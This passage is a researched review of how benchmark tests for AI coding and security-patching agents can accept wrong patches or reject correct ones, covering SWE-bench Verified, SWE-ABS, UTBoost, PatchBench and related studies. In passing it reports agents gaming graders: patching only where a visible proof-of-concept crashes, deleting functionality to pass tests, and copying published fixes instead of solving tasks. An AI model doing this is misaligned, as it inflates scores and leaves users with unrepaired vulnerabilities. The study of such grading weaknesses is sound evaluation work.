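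To see which faults each kind of test can detect, La and colleagues also planted 567 faults in copies of the reference solutions. The whole test suite caught 550 of them (97%). For faults inside a single function, integration tests caught 51% and end-to-end tests 42%. End-to-end tests caught more than integration tests did for the 67 faults in how the server and clients share information. The suite caught 65 of these, including 55 that no unit or integration test detected. The suite would probably catch less than 97% of new faults, because La and colleagues had used these planted faults to find and strengthen weak tests.

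One of the 17 missed faults resembles patch C. A timer that should keep adding computer-controlled opponents to the game ran only once, so no more appeared after the first wave. The test checked that the timer was running when the match began but never waited for a second wave.

GameEngineBench ties its tests more closely to the task description than SWE-bench does. La and colleagues matched 1,032 of the 1,114 tests to particular requirements. Of the 821 submissions that ran but failed at least one test, all but two failed at least one of these matched tests. The tests are C++ code that the grader compiles together with the submission, so they may still depend on names in the code, but only 24 submissions failed to compile.

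Two experts in game development also reviewed 195 graded submissions, five for each of 39 randomly chosen tasks. They confirmed the test result every time. The two experts initially agreed with each other on 27 of the 30 submissions they both reviewed, which is the 90% agreement that La and colleagues report. The other three involved ambiguous task descriptions or uncertainty about the program's behaviour, and the experts settled them by discussion.

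A perfect record on 195 submissions is strong evidence, but it covers only 39 tasks. An unfair test would probably affect several submissions for the same task. If six of the 110 tasks had faulty tests, a random sample of 39 would miss all six about 7% of the time. La and colleagues had also revised the tests and instructions after studying failures in earlier runs of the same eleven systems. The tests might still reject a valid solution from a new system if none of these eleven had tried it.

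When La and colleagues regraded all 1,210 submissions on fresh machines, 10 of 11,307 individual test results changed, but no verdicts did. Their tests fix the starting positions and wait for a particular state rather than a set time, although four are still sensitive to how busy the machine is.

### CUA-SWE

*CUA-SWE* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) contains 105 tasks built from websites, games, mobile apps and tools for operating online services. Agents can edit the code and use the running application through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. When an agent finishes, the grader applies its edits to a clean copy of the project, rebuilds the application and runs tests that the agent could not see or change. The patch must produce the requested behaviour, preserve certain existing behaviour and change only what the task permits.

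Some of these tests operate the application as a user would, then check data the user can't see, such as the positions stored for a game board. This is more exact than reading the screen, but it brings back some dependence on the program's internal structure.

Like SWE-bench, CUA-SWE requires the original program to fail the tests and a reference repair to pass them. It also requires plausible but incomplete repairs to fail. In one task, clearing a date field should remove the chosen date, but typing an invalid date should leave the previous one in place. A repair that removes the date in both cases would pass a test that only clears the field, so the tests have to cover both cases.

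The number puzzle 2048 shows how much a scripted test can control. In the faulty version, a key still held down after a restart could change the new board. The test fixes the random seed so that the same tiles always appear, then records a fresh board and a series of moves. Next, it restarts the game in each available way while holding down a direction key, and checks that the board and the moves that follow match the recording. It also checks that holding a key still works during normal play, because a patch could otherwise pass by ignoring held keys.

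Hidden tests sometimes catch errors that an agent's own checks miss. In the game Core Ball, where the player shoots pins at a rotating ball, an agent repaired the code and wrote a replay that attached four pins and restarted the game without trouble. The patch failed the hidden tests because it attached pins slightly after they arrived, and when the game rejected a pin for hitting another, the program still recorded the rejected pin's position as occupied.

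The incomplete repairs protect mainly against mistakes that the people and models who built the tasks thought of. CUA-SWE's headline score also measures more than whether the patch is correct, because a task counts as solved only if the agent used its tools as the rules require. For websites and mobile apps, the rules include looking at screenshots, so a correct patch from an agent that worked only from the source code would count as a failure.

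## Weak tests that accept wrong fixes

CUA-SWE checks that its tests reject plausible but incomplete repairs. Most benchmarks take their tests from pull requests, where developers only needed to confirm that their own patch worked. Years before language models could fix bugs, researchers in automated program repair had already seen weak tests accept wrong fixes.

### Repairs that deleted the broken feature

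Many early repair tools used a method called generate-and-validate. Each tool started with a faulty program and a set of tests, at least one of which failed because of the bug. It tried many small edits, such as deleting a statement or copying one from elsewhere in the program, and kept any version that passed all the tests. GenProg is a well-known tool of this kind, and its developers reported in 2012 that it had fixed 55 of 105 defects.

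Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, reran GenProg's 414 published patches and compared the programs' output with the correct output. Only 110 patches, covering 18 defects, passed. The others had originally passed because the grading was faulty. For libtiff, a library for image files, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked that the program finished without reporting an error but not whether the image it produced was correct. For the programming language PHP, the grader used the patched version of PHP to run the test script as well as the tests. A patch that made PHP crash could therefore also crash the script, which the grader counted as a pass.

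When Qi and colleagues examined the 110 plausible patches, they found correct ones for only two of the 105 defects. Of those patches, 104 amounted to removing part of the program. Often, one test triggered the bug and no other test used the feature that contained it, so the tool could make the failing test pass by deleting the feature. To test how well deletion alone would work, Qi and colleagues wrote Kali, a tool that can only delete code. It produced plausible patches for 27 defects and correct ones for three, which is slightly better than GenProg.

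The researchers also corrected the test scripts, added tests that exposed the wrong patches and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches, all incorrect. After they added two more tests to catch those, it produced none. *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017) similarly reports that, for 224 bugs in another collection, extra tests changed the tools' patches but did little to turn wrong ones into right ones. These results are disappointing for anyone building a repair tool, but the added tests did reject wrong patches, which is all a grader has to do.

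Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015), in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, studied the same problem under more controlled conditions. They collected 998 faulty versions of six small C programs from an introductory programming course. Each program had two independent test suites. The instructor wrote one from the assignment text, and the researchers generated the other, largely automatically, to run every branch of a model solution. They gave a repair tool one suite and judged its patch with the other. They say a patch overfits if it passes the first suite but fails the second, because it suits those particular tests and not the assignment.

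Both tools in the study produced such patches, which often broke behaviour that the first suite hardly tested. Suites that ran more of the code led to better patches. If a program already passed most tests, the tools were as likely to break tests in the second suite as to fix them. The students also overfitted when they corrected their own programs, although they couldn't see the tests and learned only how many they had passed. These programs are tiny, with model solutions of 13 to 24 lines, but the students' results suggest that hiding the tests is not enough to prevent overfitting.

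GenProg had access to the tests and searched for any patch that would pass them. An AI system on SWE-bench can't do this, but its wrong patch can still pass if the mistake affects behavior the developers didn't test.

### Code that no test runs and results that no test checks

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) distinguish two weaknesses in a test suite. A coverage gap is code that the patch affects but no test runs. A semantic blind spot is a mistake that the tests miss even though they run the code. Programmers can find coverage gaps with a tool that records which lines run during a test, but that tool won't reveal a blind spot. In sympy-22714, for instance, SymPy's tests run the changed condition with evaluation both on and off. A coverage report would therefore show no gap, but the tests still miss the mistake in CodeStory's patch.

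Another blind spot is in the Django task django-10973. Django can start psql, the command-line program for the database PostgreSQL, and has to give it the user's password. The issue asked for Django to start psql with Python's `subprocess.run` and to pass the password in an environment variable, a named value that one program hands to another when starting it. Python accepts only strings as environment variables, so the developers converted the password first:

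```
if passwd:
    subprocess_env['PGPASSWORD'] = str(passwd)
```

Yu, Cao and colleagues found 25 AI-written patches that store `passwd` without converting it with `str`. These patches pass the hidden test because its password, `'secret'`, is already a string, but they cause an error if the password is the number 123456. The test has complete coverage because it runs the line in question, but it doesn't include a password that needs converting. An added test with a numeric password rejects all 25.

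It is less clear that the 25 patches are wrong. The issue, as Yu, Cao and colleagues summarise it, doesn't mention numeric passwords. The patches fail on a legitimate input if Django allows such passwords, but are correct if it requires strings. The paper explains what Python requires of environment variables, but not what Django permits in its settings. The number of patches is another reason for doubt. The paper's main evaluation covers 30 systems, and if the 25 patches come from those, most of the leading systems left out the conversion. They may all have made the same mistake, or the task may have given them little reason to expect a number.

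The task seaborn-3010 is a clearer case. Seaborn is a library for drawing charts, and the issue was a request to make its curve-fitting function handle missing data in the inputs x and y. The original test has missing values in both. An agent from IBM wrote a patch that removes the missing values from x and y separately, then raises an error if the two lists no longer have the same length. The patch passes the original test but fails when only x has a missing value, which the issue plainly covers.

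### Two ways to add tests

Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, found the seaborn fault with a tool of the same name, which uses the language model GPT-4o to add unit tests to SWE-bench tasks. The model reads the issue and the original tests, chooses where in the project a new test belongs, and writes it. UTBoost runs the test on the reference patch and on the AI system's patch. If the results differ, two of the authors decide whether the original tests were inadequate.

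Researchers found inadequate tests in 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. For these tasks, new tests showed that 92 of the 584 AI-written patches that had passed were wrong. The researchers also found a fault in the program that reads SWE-bench's test logs. If a test's entry took up two lines, the program could mistake a comment such as "Regression for #9362" for the test's name. Correcting this fault showed that 79 patches on Verified had failed, including some that the new tests had also caught. Together, the two corrections lowered the scores of the leading systems of December 2024 from 55.0% and 54.2% to 53.6% each.

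The SWE-ABS tool, from the paper of the same name, relies much more heavily on the reference patch. It first gives GPT-5 the issue, the reference patch and the original tests, and prompts it to write a broader set of tests that the reference patch passes.

In a step that Yu, Cao and colleagues call decoupling, the model then reviews its own tests for details that only the reference patch would satisfy. In one task, astropy-13033, the developers had corrected a misleading error message about missing table columns. The model's first test required the exact wording of a whole message. Its revised test checks only for the column names and a few phrases, including "expected", "found" and "first column". It is more lenient, but it would still reject a clear message that used other words.

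To find coverage gaps, SWE-ABS has to know which lines matter to the patch. It works this out by program slicing, which traces how values pass from one line to another. Suppose that the online shop contains this code and a patch changes the second line:

```
rate = find_rate(code)
total = total * (1 - rate)
if total < 20:
    shipping = 5
```

Tracing backwards from the changed line leads to the first line, which sets the discount rate. Tracing forwards leads to the condition, which uses the new total, and to the shipping charge, which depends on the condition. A test with a 100-euro cart never reaches the last line. SWE-ABS would report that line to the model, which would have to write a test with a smaller cart. SWE-ABS keeps the slice manageable by staying within the function or class that the patch changed, so it can miss effects elsewhere in the project.

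Finding blind spots requires a different method, mutation testing. Programmers create faulty versions of a program, called mutants, and check how many the tests detect. La and colleagues did this for GameEngineBench. Traditional tools make mechanical edits, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign. SWE-ABS instead uses a language model to generate up to two mutants per task that look like reasonable fixes and pass the original tests but contain an error.

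For example, the astronomy library Astropy had to accept "NO", which marks missing data in one file format, in any mix of capital and lowercase letters. The reference patch converts the text to capitals before comparing it. The mutant accepts "NO" and "no" but not "No", and it passes because the original tests cover only "NO" and "no".

Three language models vote on whether each mutant is relevant to the issue and whether it behaves differently from the reference patch. If a relevant mutant behaves differently but passes all the tests written so far, GPT-5 has to write a test that the mutant fails and the reference patch passes. If a mutant behaves the same as the reference patch but fails a test, GPT-5 has to loosen that test.

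### Rejected patches on SWE-bench Verified

Yu, Cao and colleagues ran the new tests on all 11,041 passing patches from the 30 systems ranked highest on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025. They count a task as strengthened if at least one of these patches now fails.

| Added tests | Tasks strengthened | Passing patches rejected | Average fall in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTBoost | 10 of 500 (2.0%) | 105 (1.0%) | 0.70 points |
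| SWE-ABS | 251 of 500 (50.2%) | 2,184 (19.78%) | 14.56 points |

The top system, TRAE with the model Doubao-Seed-Code, fell from 78.80% to 62.20% and from first place to fifth. Live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro Preview rose from second to first with 65.40%. All 30 systems changed rank, but only 8.4 points separated first from last, so small changes in score could change the order. UTBoost's tests changed 24 of the ranks by rejecting only 105 patches.

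Some of the rejected patches are wrong under any interpretation of the task. For example, the Sonar Foundation Agent patched the code that the documentation tool Sphinx uses to turn Python expressions back into text. The patch leaves out the parentheses around a tuple inside square brackets. This is fine for `A[1, 2]`, but it turns `A[()]` into `A[]`, which is not valid Python. The original tests don't catch the error because they contain no empty tuple.

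The comparison is somewhat unfair to UTBoost, the older tool. Its developers counted 26 tasks with inadequate tests, not 10, but they used patches from 2024. A task counts as strengthened only if the new tests catch a mistake by one of the systems under test, and newer systems may avoid mistakes that older ones made. UTBoost also used an older model and did not give it the reference patch. The first tests that GPT-5 wrote for SWE-ABS, before any slicing or mutants, already strengthened 190 tasks. Filling coverage gaps raised this to 198, and the mutants raised it to 251. Most of the gain over UTBoost therefore came before SWE-ABS used slicing or mutants. After those first tests, blind spots accounted for many more of the newly strengthened tasks than the remaining coverage gaps did.

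### Correct patches among the rejections

SWE-ABS is particularly likely to add tests that reject correct patches, because its model is given the reference patch and could turn any of the developers' choices into a test requirement. Yu, Cao and colleagues therefore inspected the tests for all 500 tasks by hand and found that 53 (10.6%) had tests that enforced details specific to the reference patch.

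In one case, pytest-7205, the testing tool pytest crashed when it tried to display certain binary values. The developers switched to a safer display function and limited its output to 42 characters. The issue doesn't mention a limit, but the new tests enforced it, so patches that stopped the crash but displayed more text failed.

The results in the table already include corrections to these 53 tasks. Leaving the tasks out reduces the number of strengthened tasks to 206 and the number of rejected patches to 1,683, or 15.2%. The average score still falls by 11.22 points, so the finding that many wrong patches pass doesn't depend on the corrected tests.

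The 10.6% is a share of all 500 tasks, including about half in which the new tests rejected nothing, so it is not the share of rejections that were mistaken. If each of the 53 faulty sets of tests rejected at least one patch before the correction, then about a fifth of the tasks with any rejections (53 of 259) had unfair tests. Yu, Cao and colleagues don't report how many individual rejections were mistaken.

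The automatic safeguard against unfair tests is also weaker than it looks. It loosens a test only when a mutant equivalent to the reference patch fails it. The model is told to write wrong patches, so it produces equivalent mutants by accident. In the paper's example, the model described its mutant as changing how Matplotlib draws grid lines, but the mutant only removed a comment. A near-copy of the reference patch can't show whether the tests would accept a different design, such as patch B in the shop example.

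Humans agreed with the models' votes on 98 of 100 mutants, but both were deciding whether a mutant was equivalent to the reference patch. They had no category for a patch that behaves differently and is still correct. SWE-ABS can label such a patch as wrong and then write a test to reject it, and only the later manual inspection could catch the mistake. An analysis of 100 rejected patches also has no category for correct ones. It attributes 47 to faulty logic, 35 to incomplete fixes and the rest to less common types of error.

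That inspection classified every task's tests as fair or unfair, whereas Wang and colleagues, using PatchDiff, could not reach a verdict on about two-thirds of the differences they examined. SWE-ABS may have resolved many such cases in favour of the reference patch, as it did in django-10973. Its 19.78% is best read as the share of passing patches that fail a stricter standard, and the share that are incorrect is probably lower. A more precise estimate would require people who had not seen the reference patches to judge a sample of the rejected patches, with the option to answer "undecided".

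### Weak tests on harder tasks

Yu, Cao and colleagues also applied SWE-ABS to 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. Pro's tasks are harder because they require larger changes, and the best system at the time solved 45.89% of the public ones, far below the top score on Verified. SWE-ABS still strengthened the tests for 97 of the 150 tasks (64.7%), which lowered scores by an average of 16.46 points, slightly more than on Verified. Pro's tests also come from pull requests, and test writers can miss more behaviour when a change is large.

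The two percentages are not directly comparable. Yu, Cao and colleagues chose only Pro tasks that at least one system had passed, whereas the 500 Verified tasks include some that no system solved, which SWE-ABS therefore could not strengthen. On the other hand, they had patches from only 13 systems for Pro, so the new tests had fewer mistakes to catch. They report checking for unfair tests only in Verified, so in some of the 97 tasks the new tests may have rejected only correct patches.

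## Security patches: stopping the crash without repairing the fault

Benchmarks for security repairs often grade a patch with a single input. A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker can exploit, and people who report one often attach a proof-of-concept input (PoC), such as a damaged image file that makes an image viewer crash. In many of these bugs, the program reads or writes outside the memory it has reserved. That doesn't always cause a crash, so testers build the program with a sanitizer, a tool that checks memory accesses while the program runs and stops it with a report when one is invalid. The grader applies the patch, rebuilds the program and runs it on the PoC. If the sanitizer reports nothing, the patch passes.

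For a program that reads files, rerunning the proof-of-concept (PoC) input is an end-to-end test, but it checks only that one input no longer causes one symptom, not what the program does instead. Le, Shi and Xing (2026) surveyed 13 benchmarks and datasets in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* and found that three (SEC-bench, ARVO and ExtractFix) grade patches by the PoC alone.

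### Symptom, root cause and intended behaviour

A program can crash far from the code that contains the mistake. mruby, a small version of the programming language Ruby, compiles a program into simple instructions, which a component called the virtual machine carries out. The compiler passes up to 14 function arguments one by one and must pack 15 or more into an array, which the virtual machine then reads. In one kind of assignment, two extra values count towards the total, so the compiler should start packing at 13 ordinary arguments, but one of its checks used 14. With 13 ordinary arguments, the virtual machine therefore received 15 unpacked values, treated the first as the address of an array and read memory outside the permitted area.

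*PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares two patches for this bug. The developers corrected the number in the compiler. An AI agent instead made the virtual machine check, at the point where it had crashed, that the first argument is an array. This stops the reported crash, but other parts of the virtual machine read arguments without such a check, so a similar assignment still causes an invalid read. If the first argument happens to be an array, the virtual machine unpacks it as though it held all the arguments, and the program continues with the wrong values.

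The symptom here is the invalid read, and the root cause is the wrong number in the compiler. The intended behaviour is that the assignment receives the arguments the programmer wrote. A patch that deleted this kind of assignment from the language would remove the root cause and would also pass the PoC, but it would not provide the intended behaviour.

### Two patches for PHP's `range()`

In PHP, `range(a, b)` returns a list of values from *a* to *b*. PHP lets programmers mix numbers and strings, so `range(9.9, '0')` should convert the string `'0'` to a number and count down from 9.9 in steps of one.

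The faulty version checked whether both arguments were strings by adding the internal codes for their types and comparing the total with the total for two strings. Some pairs of different types had the same total, so PHP treated a number as a string and crashed. Le, Shi and Xing give the crashing call as `range(9.9, [])`, where `[]` is an empty array. PHP need not return a list for that call. According to PHP's changelog, quoted in *PHP 8.3*, a ticket from the developers of the learning platform Moodle, `range()` now raises an error if a boundary is an array.

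The developers replaced the sum with a direct check for mixed arguments. Le and colleagues compare this with a more defensive patch, which raises an error just before the faulty read if either argument is not a string. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's existing tests, but the defensive one also raises an error for the legitimate call `range(9.9, '0')`. Only the test the developers added with their fix distinguishes the two patches, because it makes this call and compares the result with the exact list expected.

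The bug report that Le and colleagues cite actually gives `range(9.9, '0')` as the crashing call. This call fits the defensive patch better, because the patch's check comes directly before the faulty read and can only reject calls that used to get that far. A grader could then run the call that the patch wrongly rejects and still pass the patch, because an error message is not a crash. Le and colleagues' PoC scripts are designed to ignore ordinary errors. This is sensible, because rejecting a malformed input is often the right repair, but it means another test has to check the legitimate inputs.

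### Four grading phases for 112 bugs

To measure how often this matters, Le and colleagues collected 112 past bugs from 84 open-source projects: 25 bugs in C or C++, 62 in Go and 25 in Rust. The PoCs for Go and Rust are short programs that call a library directly, so they are closer to unit tests than to end-to-end tests. The grader has four phases:

1. Build the project with the patch.
2. Run each PoC ten times, because some bugs cause a crash only occasionally. No run may trigger the vulnerability.
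3. Run the project's existing tests.
4. Add the tests that the developers wrote for their own fix, and run the tests again.

A patch counts as resolving the bug only if it passes all four phases. The tests in phase 4 come from the same kind of source as SWE-bench's fail-to-pass tests, so the study shows what security benchmarks miss when they leave such tests out. Le and colleagues excluded bugs whose fix came without tests and required the developers' patch to pass all four phases.

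In one of three experiments, they ran three Claude models with the same agent software, OpenCode.

| Model | PoC no longer crashes | Existing tests pass | Developers' tests pass | PoC passes but developers' tests fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 87 of 112 (77.7%) | 97.3% | 49 (43.8%) | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95 (84.8%) | 94.6% | 54 (48.2%) | 41 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 101 (90.2%) | 94.6% | 68 (60.7%) | 33 |

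Of the 101 Opus 4.7 patches that stopped the crash, 33 failed the developers' tests. The existing tests were little help, since nearly all patches passed them.

From Sonnet 4.0 to Opus 4.7, the number of bugs with a passing PoC rose by 14, and the number with passing developers' tests rose by 19. The paper's abstract says newer models improved only marginally on the developers' tests, which fairly describes the step from Sonnet 4.0 to Sonnet 4.5 but not the whole series. The gap between the two pass rates shrank from 33.9 to 29.5 percentage points, which is still large. The sample is small and Le and colleagues ran each model only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

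### Build instructions and visible PoCs

The other two experiments used Sonnet 4.0 and varied what the agent knew. In one, the agent either received the commands for building and testing the project or had to work them out. With the commands, its patches passed the PoC test for 23 of the 25 C and C++ bugs, up from 18, but passed the developers' tests for only nine, up from seven. The commands made little difference in Go and Rust, where most projects build in the same way.

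In the remaining experiment, the agent could see the PoC that the grader would use. For the 62 Go bugs, the number of patches that passed the PoC rose from 43 to 59, but the number that passed the developers' tests rose only from 26 to 30. An agent that can see the grading input can write a patch that passes on that input without repairing the fault, as GenProg did with its tests.

For C and C++, showing the agent the PoC changed neither number. Le and colleagues' explanation is that a short Go program shows which function to call and what to expect, whereas the agent can learn little from a binary file. The agent also already had the sanitizer's report for these bugs. But it had hardly any room to improve, because it had stopped 23 of the 25 crashes without seeing the PoC.

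### A correct fix that failed

The developers' tests can also fail a patch for reasons unrelated to its behaviour. In Fiber, a web framework written in Go, an agent running in Anthropic's Claude Code correctly repaired a vulnerability. It then expanded an existing test to cover the repair and added an import the test needed. The maintainers had renamed and rewritten the same test and added the same import.

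The grader tried to insert the maintainers' changes line by line but could not find the original lines, so it discarded the whole test patch and recorded a failure without testing the agent's repair. Le and colleagues found such collisions in about 32% of cases in one complete run. Their grader now restores the affected test files before adding the maintainers' tests. They also recommend reporting failed tests separately from failures to install the tests.

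A safety check in Claude Code also caused false failures. It calls a smaller model before each command, but the test setup hadn't connected that model, so every command waited about 120 seconds. An agent that runs out of time because of this delay looks like one that couldn't repair the bug. Le and colleagues also caught agents copying published fixes instead of solving the task, a problem discussed later.

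### PatchBench

Shen, Li and colleagues began with SEC-bench, whose 300 C and C++ tasks each come with a proof-of-concept input that triggers the crash and a sanitizer report that lists the chain of function calls leading to it. OpenAI's agent Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 97.3% of the tasks. In 92 of the tasks, the developers had repaired a function outside the reported chain, but 64% of the agent's patches for those tasks changed a function inside it. Some bugs can be repaired properly in more than one place, so this doesn't prove that the patches were wrong, but it suggests that the agent often chose where to patch based on where the program crashed.

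PatchBench contains 213 tasks from 32 C and C++ projects, and in every task the code that needs repair is outside the crash report's chain of calls. To make it harder for agents to reproduce a fix from memory, Shen and colleagues moved each old bug into a newer version of its project and rewrote the surrounding code. They also checked every reference patch by hand, because the source dataset, ARVO, sometimes misidentifies the fix. For the graphics library Skia, the supposed fix only changed how the test program interpreted its input, so the PoC stopped crashing although the bug was still there.

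The grader needs inputs beyond the original PoC. It gets them by fuzzing, which means automatically generating many variations of an input and running the program on each. One ten-minute session, which stays close to the path the PoC takes through the program, found a median of 33 further crashing inputs per bug. Another, which explores more widely, found a median of four.

The grader then sorts the inputs by running them on the faulty program and on a copy with the reference patch.

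- If an input triggers the bug in the faulty program but causes no error in the repaired copy, the agent's version must not cause a sanitizer error either. It may reject the input or process it.
- If an input causes an error in neither program, the agent's version must also run without one, and its output must match that of the repaired copy.

The agent's version must also pass every project unit test that the repaired copy passes. PatchDiff compared individual functions, but this grader compares the program's final output, so differences in internal steps don't count against a patch.

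| Agent and model | Stops the original crash | Stops the related crashes too | Passes all checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 44.1% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |
| Average of all 11 agents | 83.1% | 65.9% | 45.3% |

On average, the agents stopped the original crash in 83.1% of tasks but solved only 45.3%. Ranking agents by the PoC is also misleading, because OpenHands with GPT-5 stopped far more of the original crashes than OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash but solved slightly fewer tasks. The solved rate would probably be higher on ordinary security bugs, because Shen and colleagues chose tasks in which the crash report doesn't lead directly to the fault.

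Codex produced 81 patches that stopped the original crash but failed another check. Of these, 41 only added an incomplete check or similar guard near the crash. In the chemistry library RDKit, for instance, Codex enlarged one storage area just before the program would have overrun it, but with other inputs, the same bad values reached different areas. Other agents removed too much code. Buttercup, a system built for a US government security competition, prevented an overflow in the network analysis library nDPI by deleting the whole block of code that extracts information about encrypted connections. More than a decade earlier, GenProg had also passed tests by deleting functionality.

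Some wrong patches pass even PatchBench's checks. In a manual review, Shen and colleagues found that 7.1% of the Codex patches that had passed left the root cause partly unrepaired. Excluding those patches would lower Codex's solved rate from 59.2% to about 55%.

### 1Password's six vulnerabilities

*How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) summarises a smaller study by 1Password, which sells password-management software. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made 6,480 attempts to repair six recently disclosed vulnerabilities, each of which required changes in several places. 1Password excluded 400 attempts in which a model appeared to look for the published fix. Of the remaining patches, 26.0% repaired the vulnerability cleanly and 20.1% repaired it but wrongly changed other behaviour. The other 53.9% left the vulnerability open, introduced a new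 one, or both.

The 26.0% depends partly on the prompts, some of which deliberately contained false information. The share of clean repairs was 31% with correct guidance and 15% with incorrect guidance.

One of the six vulnerabilities was in Spring AI, where an attacker could send text to a component that evaluates it as code. Both models often neutralised selected characters in the text, which could block the string in the PoC. A proper repair replaces the component with a restricted one, which also blocks other attack strings. 1Password found similar weaknesses in more than a third of the patches it had counted as repairing the vulnerability.

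The percentages are less reliable than the number of attempts suggests, because the sample included only six vulnerabilities and the results varied considerably between them. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, also explains that the same two models wrote and graded the patches. Both models graded each patch, and the system flagged disagreements for human review. Two models can agree and still be wrong, so the study's examples are more useful than its percentages.

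### Do the developers' tests demand too much?

Some patches that stop the crash but fail the developers' tests may be correct and merely use a different design. The defensive PHP patch is not one of them, because it rejects a conversion that is part of PHP's documented behaviour. But Le and colleagues concede that other tests may be too narrow, and they don't report how many of Opus 4.7's 33 disputed patches were valid alternatives. They suggest treating the pass rate on developers' tests as a lower bound on patch quality. The number of correct patches would then be between 68 and 101 out of 112, provided that the developers' tests never accept a wrong patch, though weak tests can do so.

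*I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated* (2026) uses a small benchmark of 20 vulnerabilities in Python projects, with tests that Claude Sonnet wrote from the maintainers' fixes. Five of the tests rejected valid alternative fixes, and correcting them raised the models' scores by three to seven percentage points. After the correction, the best model still solved only 50% of the tasks. In one failed attempt, on the web application JupyterHub, a model tightened the wrong exemption in a security check. The patch passed every existing test but left the vulnerability open.

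PatchBench depends less on the maintainers' design, although its comparison of outputs could still reject a valid alternative. Shen and colleagues inspected all 18 Codex patches that failed only this comparison and judged them all wrong. Without the comparison, the average solved rate would rise by 8.1 percentage points to 53.4%, still about 30 points below the rate for the original PoC.

Much of the remaining gap comes from patches that are wrong whichever design the maintainers preferred. On average, the agents stopped the original crash in 83.1% of tasks, but stopped both it and the related crashes in only 65.9%. In about 17% of tasks, then, the patch blocked the reported input, but another input still triggered the same bug.

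## Strict tests that reject right fixes

In the security study by Le and colleagues, some correct patches may have failed the developers' tests only because they used a different design. OpenAI's audits of coding benchmarks distinguish three faults that can make a correct patch fail. An overly strict test enforces an implementation detail that the task does not specify. An underspecified task omits a requirement that the tests enforce and a programmer could not reasonably infer. A misleading task statement points towards the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests.

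All three could occur with the shop's discount code. A hidden test that imports patch A's function `has_code` would be overly strict, because patch B would fail it for lacking a function that nobody requested. If the developers' pull request also made the shop refuse expired codes, and their tests checked this, the task would be underspecified, because the issue mentions only repeated codes. If the issue gave the right price as 90 euros but the tests accepted only 89, the statement would be misleading.

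A benchmark's maintainers can loosen an overly strict test or add a missing requirement to the task description. If the description and the tests contradict each other, the maintainers first have to decide which is right. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes such a contradiction in an OpenLibrary task from SWE-Bench Pro. The description specified one space, but the hidden test accepted only two. A system that follows this description will fail, whereas a system can still pass an overly strict test if it makes the same choice as the developers.

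A task can have both a vague issue and unsuitable tests. OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions*, a guide for the people who screened the benchmark in 2024, uses scikit-learn-14520, from the original SWE-bench, as an example of both. A user of the machine-learning library scikit-learn noticed that a function ignored its `copy` setting and asked whether he was missing something. A programmer might reasonably make the setting work. The developers instead decided to phase it out, and the hidden test checks for a warning whose exact wording they agreed on while discussing the pull request.

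### A function the issue never names

Pylint, a tool for checking Python code, includes pyreverse, a program that draws class diagrams. Python programmers can note in their code what type a value should have. For example, `a: str` means that `a` should be text. According to the issue in pylint-4551, pyreverse ignored these notes. The person who opened the issue wanted the diagram to show "something like `a : String`".

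The developers' solution included a new function, `get_annotation`, and their test file contains this line:

```
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
```

The issue doesn't mention `get_annotation`. A programmer could do the same work inside an existing function or give the new function another name, and the diagrams would be just as good. But the whole test file would then crash at the import, as it did for patch B. OpenAI reports that many valid solutions fail this way.

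An end-to-end test could run pyreverse and read the diagram, so it wouldn't need `get_annotation`. It would still have to deal with the words "something like". Python's name for the type is `str`, so a diagram with `a : str` arguably does what the issue asks. The test would have to accept both forms, or the task description would have to specify one.

### Three issues in one pull request

SymPy's function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` looks for whole numbers *x* such that *xⁿ* and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. The issue in sympy-18199 reports that the function misses the solution *x* = 0 when *a* is divisible by *p*, in which case both remainders are 0. The issue's example is `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)`, which doesn't return 0. A short check for this case would fix the fault.

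The pull request resolved two other issues with the same function. According to its description, `nthroot_mod` now supports composite moduli (values of *p* that are not prime), which is a much larger job. If *p* is prime, at most two remainders have a square that leaves remainder 1 when divided by *p*, but for *p* = 15 there are four (1, 4, 11 and 14). A common method is to solve the problem separately for the prime factors 3 and 5, then combine the answers.

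The AI system receives only the issue about the missing zero, while the hidden tests cover all three issues. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the described issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two. An end-to-end test would not solve this problem, because the task description omits part of what the program should do.

### Why tests from pull requests have these faults

The developers in both projects had good reasons to write their tests this way. The function `get_annotation` already existed when the pylint developers tested it, and calling it directly is ordinary unit testing. Anyone who renames it later can update the test in the same pull request. The test is unfair only when a benchmark applies it to a patch by someone who has never seen the function.

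Issues cause similar trouble because people write them to start a conversation. A maintainer can ask about an unclear request, and the developers may agree on a wording or expand the task while discussing the pull request. OpenAI gives this as a reason why problem descriptions, merged code and tests often don't match. The tests include whatever the developers decided in that discussion, which the AI system never sees.

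SWE-bench's automatic checks can't detect the mismatch between pull request and issue in pylint-4551 and sympy-18199, because the reference patches for both tasks pass all their tests. *PAIChecker* (2026) analysed all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and found a mismatch of this kind in 68 of them (13.6%).

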